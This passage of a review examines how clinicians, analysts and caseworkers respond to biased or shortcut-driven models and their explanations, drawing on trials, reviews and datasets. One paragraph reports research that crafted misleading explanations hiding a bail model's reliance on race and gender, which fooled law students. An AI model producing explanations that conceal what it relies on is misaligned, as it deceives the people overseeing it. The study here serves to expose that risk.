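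The clinicians judged the first two patients without a model, and 73% of these judgements were correct. For the next six, they also saw a model's rating of how likely each disease was. Inside Precision Medicine reports that the ratings came from a sound model for three of these patients and from a biased one for the other three. For the last patient, they saw advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the ratings, while the other 231 saw only the ratings.

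Jabbour and colleagues deliberately trained the biased models to use the wrong evidence. One model, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these explanations were obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

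| Model | Change in accuracy, rating only | Change in accuracy, rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

All the changes are from the 73% baseline. (Inside Precision Medicine gives the last figure as 9.3.) Clinicians lost 11 points when they used the biased model, and the heat maps recovered only about 2 of them. Even this small recovery may not mean that some clinicians spotted the fault, because heat maps also added 1.5 points when the model had no fault.

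Most of the loss without heat maps came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. A wrong diagnosis of pneumonia can lead to unnecessary antibiotics and a delay in treating the real cause.

The survey could have made the problem look worse than it would be on a hospital ward. The clinicians could not examine the patients or order another test, and nobody would be harmed if they were wrong. They also saw a biased model's ratings for only three patients, which gave them little chance to notice that it diagnosed pneumonia in everyone over 80. But the fault was plainer than most real ones would be, and clinicians on a busy ward have less time to study a heat map.

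The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical AI software, expects clinicians to be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations. The University of Michigan says FDA guidance calls on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can do this. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers wrote that FDA guidance has highlighted the value of explanations for interpreting models.

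Every clinician in the heat-map group could see what the rating was based on, and in half the cases that basis was visibly wrong. The results do not show why the heat maps failed to protect them. Some clinicians may have ignored the heat maps, some may not have known what a heat map represents, and others may have noticed the highlighted bones but trusted the rating anyway. Jabbour's view is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

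The trial tested only heat maps, so another form of explanation might still meet the FDA's aim. A sentence stating that the rating depended mainly on the patient's age would need less interpretation than a heat map, as did the concept scores in Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog breeds.

### Whether clinicians like explanations and whether they decide better

Much of the research on explanations for clinicians collects their opinions. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of a model's output on medical images. About two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. For each outcome, they also counted how many of the studies that explicitly measured it had a positive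 result.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Accuracy of decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The first three rows rely largely on clinicians' own ratings, which can mislead. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood a model's output better than they did. High trust is also a doubtful benefit because it does harm when the model is wrong.

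The figure for accuracy includes studies in which the improvement came from the model's answer and not from the explanation. In one, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. Ud Din and colleagues count this as a positive result, although the heat map added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. When the heat map led neurosurgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

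The same problem affects a well-known study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthesiologists were better at identifying patients at risk of low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model and its explanations than when they had neither. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points out that the study did not test the anaesthesiologists with the model's score alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

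Other studies with a low risk of bias were less favourable. In one, 45 emergency physicians received an accurate model's predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays during their normal work but did not change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer were less accurate with more detailed explanations than with a simpler display.

Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. In one, ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. The two studies with positive results tried to make clinicians reconsider. One presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis. The other showed similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

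Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and medical concepts are more promising than heat maps. This is plausible because comparing cases is closer to how physicians normally reason, but the evidence is thin. The two positive studies had 10 and 16 clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues call a study of 118 non-experts the strongest evidence for examples, but they cite it mainly for the participants' ratings of understanding, trust and satisfaction.

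The review also leaves out two of the largest experiments, both of which would have weakened the case for heat maps. It excluded one with 92 radiologists, in which neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical details reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, because people had designed the explanations by hand. It also omits Jabbour and colleagues' trial, and describes the field as having no randomised controlled trials.

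### Following right and wrong advice

A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), shows that explanations can improve decisions when the model is reasonably good. In it, 76 dermatologists tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified images. In the first round they saw the model's diagnosis, and in the second they saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named a recognised sign of melanoma or of a mole and marked where it appeared. The researchers had trained the model partly on signs dermatologists had labelled, so its explanations used terms the participants knew.

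Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. Of the 76 participants, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations always came in the second round, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely, citing evidence that physicians remember medical images poorly, but a second look can help even someone who does not remember the first.

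The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. In both rounds, participants paused their gaze more often on cases where their diagnosis differed from the model's. With explanations, they averaged 22.7 pauses when they disagreed with the model and 16.7 when they agreed. They therefore studied cases more closely when they disagreed, but a case where a dermatologist accepted the model's wrong answer counted as an agreement. Chanda and colleagues report no significant difference between the two rounds for images the model got wrong, apparently referring to these eye movements.

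Similar evidence comes from simulated intensive care. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians examined mannequins standing in for six patients with sepsis, then prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, with AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues, apparently describing this study, report that physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. If so, they were not using the explanations to check advice that seemed odd.

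Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) give clearer evidence of what happens with a poor model in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*. They tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms, wrists and hands. The model had done well on images from the collection it was trained on, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. Twelve of the 21 examinations showed no injury or disease, so a model that always answered "normal" would have been right just as often. Unlike Jabbour's biased models, this one failed without anyone planting a fault.

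Each participant judged three of the examinations, first without help, then with a heat map, and finally with the model's answer and its confidence as a percentage.

| Participants and cases | No help | After the heat map | After the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Everyone, model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Students, model wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
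| Radiographers, model wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

People moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, although only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. Students were more easily swayed than qualified radiographers: they reported changing their minds in 23.5% of cases after seeing the heat map and 32.7% after seeing the answer, compared with 14.3% and 19.3% for the radiographers.

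The heat map reduced accuracy most on X-rays that showed an injury or disease. Averaged across the two groups, accuracy on these X-rays fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw the heat map, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the model's answer. With only the heat map, participants could see which area had influenced the model but not its answer, so a highlight in the wrong place may have drawn their attention away from a real fracture.

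Trust in AI fell during the study, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Participants may have sensed that the model was weak without knowing which of its answers to reject. Their own accuracy was low for a yes-or-no question, perhaps because many viewed the X-rays on phones. People who are unsure of their own answers have more reason to defer to the model.

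Experience reduces the effect of wrong advice but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

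This is a large effect of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contradictory information. The run of ten correct suggestions probably made the effect stronger. But any model that did well in testing will have a similar record of correct answers by the time its shortcut first fails.

### Physicians who see the outcomes

Clinicians might learn from their patients' outcomes that a model is wrong, without needing an explanation. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, PLOS Digital Health, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians imagined using an unproven drug to treat 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw this label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether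 the patient had recovered.

The labels were false. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

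| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Useful drug: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices helped make the false label look true. Because they gave the useful drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. Someone who noticed only this difference would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. The asthma rule in the fourth section arose similarly, when better treatment made one group of patients appear to be at lower risk.

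In the second experiment, every group recovered at the same rate, so this complication did not arise. On average, physicians left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway. They still rated the drug moderately effective for both groups and more effective for the "highly sensitive" one. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in the general public.

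The physicians knew only what the screen told them about the disease, and they had no patient histories or description of how the AI worked. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the label could be reasonable under those conditions, especially for physicians who are used to following tested guidelines. This justifies the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians made after seeing all 60 outcomes. No group received the same labels from a human source, so the results do not show that AI labels are especially persuasive.

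In practice, outcomes are a weaker check than they were here. They may take weeks to appear, and patients differ in many ways besides their treatment. A hospital that wants to learn from outcomes would need to collect and compare them systematically, because an individual physician is unlikely to do this from memory.

### Fraud analysts

Results from outside medicine also depend heavily on how closely the experiment resembles the job. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts who review online purchases for a large retailer. The analysts saw a purchase's details alone, the details with a model's fraud score, or the details and score with an explanation from one of three attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP.

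The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they had only the details of the purchase. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate. Adding explanations as well recovered part of the lost accuracy. Comparing only the score with and without explanations would therefore have shown a benefit from explanations, but not that the analysts were more accurate with neither.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts, but with purchases the analysts had not seen before. The researchers thought the first experiment was unrealistic in two ways. Half of its purchases were fraudulent, whereas the true share among those that analysts review is about 15%. It also counted every mistake equally, whatever the value of the purchase.

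The researchers' own measure was the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes would cost the retailer. Approving a fraudulent purchase of value *v* costs α*v*, where α covers the lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a genuine one costs (β + δλ)*v*, where β is the chance of losing the sale, λ is the customer's expected future spending as a multiple of *v*, and δ is the chance of losing that spending. The measure is the sum of these costs divided by the total of (1 + λ)*v* for all genuine purchases.

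This can reverse a ranking. Suppose an analyst reviews nine genuine $100 purchases and one fraudulent $200 purchase, with α = 1.5, β = 0.5 and no future spending. If she approves everything, she is 90% accurate but loses $300 of a possible $900, or 33%. If she catches the fraud but wrongly blocks two genuine purchases, she is 80% accurate but loses only $100, or 11%.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also let the analysts pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work. The researchers used random and irrelevant explanations as controls, and the analysts judged 500 purchases in each condition. The researchers found no evidence that real explanations helped in this setup.

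The same three analysts took part in both experiments, so the results may reflect their personal habits. The researchers did not plant a fault in the model in either experiment. The analysts mainly reviewed purchases with middling scores, because the system approved or rejected the clearer ones automatically. The model offers little help with such cases, and a score or an explanation may distract an expert from better evidence in the purchase itself.

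### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence that professionals can resist a faulty system comes from a real error in a US child-welfare service. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score a family's risk from 1 to 20. When the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled an investigation "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

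Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes treated parts of a family's history as zero. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores from the full records and compared the workers' decisions with both sets of scores.

The workers did pay attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they chose to investigate 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the "mandatory" label, and afterwards 71%. But their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the scores on their screens.

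Workers investigated 66% of all calls that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When a call should have been labelled mandatory, the displayed score made little difference to how likely they were to investigate it, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

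The investigations support these decisions. After visiting the families in the 11-to-15 group, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

However, workers could have produced this result without noticing that any score was wrong. A worker who listened to the call, read the family's records and gave the score only some weight would agree more with the correct score, because it came from the same records. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing workers the inputs to the score might have helped them detect the fault, which implies that they had not detected it, even though they made good decisions in individual cases.

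Workers still investigated 57% of the families that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 45% of calls overall, so the wrong labels may have caused harm. Some of these families may have had fairly high correct scores, so the label may not explain the whole difference. But when the tool's scores were too high, workers clearly departed from them only in the highest range.

The most convincing explanation for why the call workers did better than the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial is that they had clearer information to check the model against. The clinicians had test results and an X-ray, but these left room for doubt, since more than a quarter of their judgements were wrong even without a model. The call workers could open the records that the score was supposed to summarise, so if the tool had missed a previous investigation, they could still read about it.

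This advantage depends on the kind of fault. In Allegheny County, the inputs were wrong and the correct ones were available elsewhere. When a model relies on a shortcut, the inputs are correct but the model uses them badly. A physician who checks an 82-year-old patient's age will find that the model had it right. To reject the rating, she has to know that the model is relying on age and that age alone does not justify the diagnosis.

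Authority to override the system explains less of the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that call workers could contradict the tool and that the county did not expect them to follow every score. But call workers sometimes needed a supervisor's permission to disagree, while the clinicians in the trial only had to tick a different box. Physicians in a hospital that makes them justify each disagreement might override the model less often than the clinicians in the trial did.

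The call workers had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, and they were deciding about real children. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Newer staff who had always worked with a score might be less used to reading the records behind it. But the clinicians were also trained to diagnose without a model, so such training cannot be enough by itself for people to notice a faulty one.

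The two studies also measured different things. Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians' accuracy with and without a biased model, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared call workers' responses to correct and incorrect scores. The clinicians may have followed the biased model less often than the sound one and still lost 11 points of accuracy, and the call workers may have made worse decisions with a wrong score than they would have with none.

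The tool in Allegheny County was relatively successful without giving explanations, which casts some doubt on the idea that explanations are the main safeguard. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, since a worker who knew a family's history would have seen that it was missing. They also suggest that workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, and so lost the information they needed to correct the score.

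## When is an expert's sense of plausibility wrong?

An expert may accept a faulty model because its explanation looks sensible, or reject a sound one because its explanation looks odd. Plausibility is sometimes a good guide, though, and a clinician in Jabbour and colleagues' trial would have been right to distrust the pneumonia model because its heat maps highlighted bones.

### Sensible explanations of faulty models

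Some saliency maps look sensible whatever the model has learned. An image network passes small filters over a picture, and many of them respond most strongly where neighbouring pixels differ, such as along the outline of a dark mole on pale skin. Even filters made of random numbers can do this, so a map based on their responses may trace the mole's edge before the network has learned anything about cancer. To check for this, developers can replace the network's trained numbers with random ones and draw the map again. If the map barely changes, it is weak evidence of what the network learned.

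Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues warn in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (2023) that such maps are especially dangerous in skin cancer diagnosis, because dermatologists look for irregular borders when they diagnose melanoma. A dermatologist who sees a bright outline may think the model has noticed an irregular border.

Two dermatologists compared five kinds of map with 100 images that a network had correctly classified as melanoma. They graded each lesion from 0 to 2 for asymmetry and for irregularity of its border, then graded each map for asymmetry and for how much of the border it highlighted. Equal grades for the lesion and map counted as total agreement, a difference of one as partial agreement, and a difference of two as none. For colour, the dermatologists directly judged how well the map's brightest areas matched the most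 abnormal colours in the lesion. The table shows how often there was total agreement and how the dermatologists ranked the five kinds of map.

| Method | Asymmetry | Border | Colour | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 52.5% | 32.6% | 34.5% | 1st and 2nd |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.5% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 2nd and 1st |
| Score-CAM | 38.0% | 36.8% | 16.0% | 3rd and 3rd |
| LIME | 57.5% | 34.7% | 14.5% | 5th and 4th |
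| Eigen-CAM | 26.0% | 32.6% | 37.5% | 4th and 5th |

Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues consider the results promising because Grad-CAM was in total or partial agreement with the dermatologists 93.6% of the time. But agreement is easy on a three-point scale, where two grades picked at random, with each value equally likely, would be in total or partial agreement 78% of the time. A map that always received the middle grade for asymmetry and borders would never be in complete disagreement with the dermatologists.

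Some of the agreement came from the shape of the maps. LIME divides a picture into irregular patches, so its maps are almost always asymmetrical, as are most melanomas. Eigen-CAM often puts a rectangle over the whole lesion, which includes any abnormal colours inside it. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues discount both results for these reasons. The dermatologists ranked these two methods last.

One dermatologist preferred Grad-CAM partly because it outlined the lesion most accurately. But the developers had removed most of the surrounding skin from the pictures before training the network, so almost anything the network used would be on the lesion. The experiment included no faulty model, so it does not show whether the dermatologists could have recognised one from its maps.

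Even an accurate map can mislead an expert if the model uses the wrong feature in the right place. *Mask of Truth* gives the example of models that check photographs of the retina for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve.

Explanations in words can leave out the feature that an expert would object to. Suppose a bail model classifies everyone of one race as likely to flee, and in its data, everyone of that race lives in one district where nobody else lives. A rule based on district would match all the model's decisions without mentioning race.

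Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, used overlaps between features to write explanations of this kind for a bail model that relied on race and gender. They tested the explanations on law students who had said beforehand that a bail model should use neither feature. Few of those shown the model's actual rules trusted it enough to deploy it, but most of those shown an explanation that left out race and gender did. The difference was large, though only about ten students saw each version. The students' objection to race and gender was sound, but they wrongly assumed that the explanation would mention every feature the model used.

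### Odd signals that proved real

Ophthalmologists cannot normally tell a man's retina from a woman's, so they might dismiss a claim that a model can. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks identified sex with an AUC of 0.97. In one of the two test sets, they estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time.

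The result for sex was the same in a British and an American collection, but both had also supplied training photographs, so neither was an external validation. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result.

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports a stricter test. A model trained on 84,743 photographs from the British collection identified the sex correctly in 86.5% of held-out photographs and in 78.6% of 252 photographs from a specialist eye hospital. It did worst on patients with disease in the fovea, the centre of the retina, where it was right 69.4% of the time. In healthy eyes at the same hospital it was right 85.4% of the time, almost as often as in the held-out test, so the signal was not peculiar to the British collection.

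What the networks use is still unclear. Poplin and colleagues asked ophthalmologists to describe the networks' heat maps without telling them what each network predicted. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but did not show how the disc differs between men and women.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, used heat maps and similar tools only to suggest possible differences between men's and women's eyes, then measured those differences. To rule out chance findings, they tested the suggested differences on 100 new photographs and retested the differences that held up on another 400. In men, the area around the optic disc was slightly darker and the blood vessels had more branches.

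These differences were real but small. The largest was 0.3 standard deviations. If the measurements followed a bell curve, guessing a person's sex from that feature would be right only about 56% of the time. Even a combination of such features would probably fall well short of the networks' performance. A more recent paper, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, describes the features responsible as still elusive.

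Some of the unexplained signal could be an artefact of how the photographs were framed. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, found signs that pretrained retinal models respond to how large the retina appears and where it sits in the frame. If photographers tended to frame men's and women's eyes differently, a network could use that difference to tell them apart. This could explain the results at the eye hospital only if the photographers there had similar habits.

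A surprising signal can matter more when it concerns treatment. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays, but Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. This had suggested that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress. Researchers tested this by training a network on X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grade a radiologist would give.

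The standard grade accounted for only 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the extra pain therefore seems to have causes that are visible in the knee but that the standard grade misses. A radiologist who judged the network by its agreement with that grade would have counted some of its most useful predictions as mistakes.

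The researchers could not identify the features the network used, but they tested some more mundane explanations. The network still predicted pain among patients of the same race or similar income, and the researchers found no evidence that it relied on image artefacts or on where patients had joined the study. However, it was a poor guide to any one person's pain. It explained 16% of the variation between patients, compared with 10% for the standard grade.

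Such checks are necessary because a network can also appear to predict things from knee X-rays that have nothing to do with knees. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes an experiment by Hill and colleagues in which a network predicted, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoided refried beans. The network had probably picked up something else in the X-rays that correlated with diet, such as traces of the clinic that took them. A physician would find this prediction absurd, but she might feel the same about a network that found pain in an apparently healthy knee, so her reaction alone would not tell her which to take seriously.

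### When removing a spurious feature does harm

An expert who correctly identifies a spurious feature may still make a model worse for some people by having it removed. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with a small mathematical example, which can be put in medical terms. Suppose an illness has three signs, A, B and C, and each one adds 2 points to a patient's true risk. The patient's record also contains a code that happens to equal

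A + 2B − 2C,

where each letter is 1 if the patient has that sign and 0 otherwise. The code has no effect on risk and adds no information for anyone who knows the signs.

The training data contain one patient, who has only sign A, so the code is 1 and the risk is 2. Many models fit this patient perfectly. The training procedure chooses the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Without the code, it gives A a weight of 2. With the code, it gives A and the code a weight of 1 each, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Neither model has learned anything directly about B or C, but the second model's predictions depend on them through the code.

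| New patient | True risk | Prediction with the code | Prediction without the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs A and B | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Signs A and C | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the code halves the error for patients with A and C but creates an error for patients with A and B. Whether the removal helps overall depends on how many patients of each kind the model is used on.

Khani and Liang found similar effects in real data. They trained a model to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick, and gave it a separate label for whether each was wearing earrings. Removing the earrings label lowered overall accuracy only from 83.5% to 82.5%. But accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.1% among people wearing both lipstick and earrings, and rose from 33.3% to 59.1% among those wearing only earrings.

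They also removed words such as "gay" from online comments that a model had to classify as toxic or harmless. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on harmless comments that had contained "gay", but fell by 40 points on toxic ones. A filter using this model would block fewer harmless comments but let more abuse through. An expert who considered only the harmless comments would think the change was a clear improvement.

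These models learned from only 500 to 1,000 labelled examples. In another of Khani and Liang's experiments, with handwritten digits, the effect shrank as the training set grew. Keeping the feature also has risks, because the original lipstick model's accuracy would fall to 66.7% if the earrings labels were changed in the least favourable way.

Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. In the lipstick experiment, Khani and Liang found that a model without information about hair colour was slightly more sensitive to changes in the earrings label. After having a feature removed, an expert therefore needs to check the new model's results for each group and what it now uses instead.

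### Four meanings of "spurious"

Experts and developers may also disagree because they mean different things by "spurious". In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other, but it can still be reliable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. Both depend on the moon, so a model could use the brightness of the night to predict the tide.

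Bell and Wang analysed 65 works on machine learning and found that researchers usually object to a correlation on one of four other grounds. They illustrate these grounds with the metal token that Zech and colleagues found in chest X-rays. The table shows how each ground applies to the token and which question an expert would have to settle first.

| Ground | Objection to the token | Question to settle first |
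|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | It has nothing to do with pneumonia | What exactly is the task? |
| Failure to generalise | It may not predict pneumonia at other hospitals | Where will people use the model? |
| Unlike human reasoning | A physician would not use it | How do physicians reason, and should the model do the same? |
| Harm | It could lead to wrong diagnoses | Which harms matter most? |

A spurious feature was defined in the first section as one whose connection to the answer will not hold in use. That definition is a version of the second ground. No model can work under all possible conditions, so anyone relying on this ground must decide which conditions matter. Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely specify them.

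All four objections apply to the token, but only some apply to other features. The signs of sex in retinal photographs are unlike anything an ophthalmologist uses, but they still predicted sex fairly well at another hospital. A model that relies on chest drains may work at many hospitals and still harm untreated patients. Online abuse targets some minorities more than other people, so words for those groups can be a reliable sign of toxicity, but a model that uses them will also penalise harmless comments by or about the same people.

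On its own, the objection that a model does not reason like a person is the weakest of the four. Many developers want models to detect things that people miss, and a model limited to what physicians already know would not have found the unexplained knee pain. But an unfamiliar feature is a good reason to test the model further, because physicians have no experience of when it might mislead them.

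These distinctions matter when an expert reports a problem. If a physician says that no doctor would use a certain feature, and a developer replies that the model worked at three other hospitals, both may be right. But if she means that the feature will direct care away from patients who need it, good results elsewhere do not address her objection.

### One model, two uses

The right verdict on a model can also depend on who will use it. In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says that the pneumonia model with the asthma rule is a good model for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

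Suppose that 8% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when hospitals treat them urgently, as they usually do, and that 20% would die without urgent treatment. The model predicts a risk of 8%, which is what an insurer needs to forecast deaths under existing care. But a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know that the risk without urgent treatment is 20%.

A physician who rejected the model because "asthma does not protect people from pneumonia" would be right about the disease but mistaken to reject the insurer's forecast. However, it would be unsafe for the insurer to use the predictions to decide whose intensive care to pay for, because the predictions hold only if patients receive that care.

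### Testing the verdict

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and seeing whether the prediction changes. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue that a heat map is only a measurement, and that an explanation should make testable predictions. They examined a model that uses microscope images of tissue to estimate the risk from bowel cancer. Earlier analyses had suggested a medically sensible explanation, in which disorganised tumour cells and tumour growing into fat raised the risk score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lowered it.

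They tested this by moving the model's field of view slightly to include one more tissue feature. Including fat cells among the tumour cells raised the score, as the explanation predicted. Including healthy glands also raised it, which contradicted the explanation, and glands elsewhere often had high scores. Immune cells raised the score in one example, but other areas containing them had low scores. A pathologist who accepted the explanation because it made medical sense would have been only partly right.

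Schirris and colleagues then measured how well the explanation predicted the model's output. They gave the language model GPT-4o the explanation and descriptions of 132 pieces of tissue, and asked it to predict the risk scores. Its predictions had an AUC of 0.62. A much cruder explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, did equally well. A deliberately irrelevant one about cows and camels scored 0.55. The extra medical detail made the explanation more convincing but not measurably more accurate. GPT-4o, which is now outdated, may have misread some of the tissue, so a better model might have made more use of the detail.

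Moving the field of view also removes tissue from the other side, so it changes more than one feature. Generated images can allow more specific changes. For example, *RoentMod* modifies chest X-rays to identify shortcuts. Hiding part of an image is simpler but can miss a shortcut. In *Mask of Truth*, hiding parts of chest X-rays gave strong evidence that models relied on irrelevant areas, but doing the same for glaucoma detection revealed no sign of a shortcut.

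When an expert wants to reject a strange signal, the better check is external validation, which tests the model on data from another site. The eye hospital's photographs provided this check for the prediction of sex. The new site should differ in the respect that worries the expert, such as the manufacturer of its scanners.

Neither test can show whether using the model would do harm. The danger of the asthma rule appears only when someone asks what would happen to patients if doctors followed the prediction. A physician may know the answer, but it is worth checking against treatment records because the Münster inspectors tended to invent explanations. If the records do not settle the question, a hospital can run the model without showing anyone its predictions, and count how many of the patients who would have been sent home based on them later needed urgent treatment.

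## Can automated searches find artefacts without experts?

An expert can judge a feature only after someone has found it. Slice discovery looks for groups of similar errors, so it misses a shortcut that causes no errors in testing. Other automated searches start from the features a model uses, whether or not its answers are right.

### Grouping saliency maps

An early search of this kind grew out of a comparison between two image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network and an older type of classifier on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 82% and 80%. Heat maps showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied mainly on the bottom left of the picture, where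 about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag from one horse-themed website.

When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Clever Hans, the horse in the paper's title, likewise could not answer without seeing his questioner's face, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

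Lapuschkin and colleagues had found the tag by looking at individual heat maps, which would take too long for a large dataset. So they developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups.

1. It computes a saliency map for every image of one class. The calculation starts from the model's output score and passes it back through the model layer by layer, so that the pixels' shares add up to the score.
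2. It shrinks each map to a grid of 20 by 20 squares.
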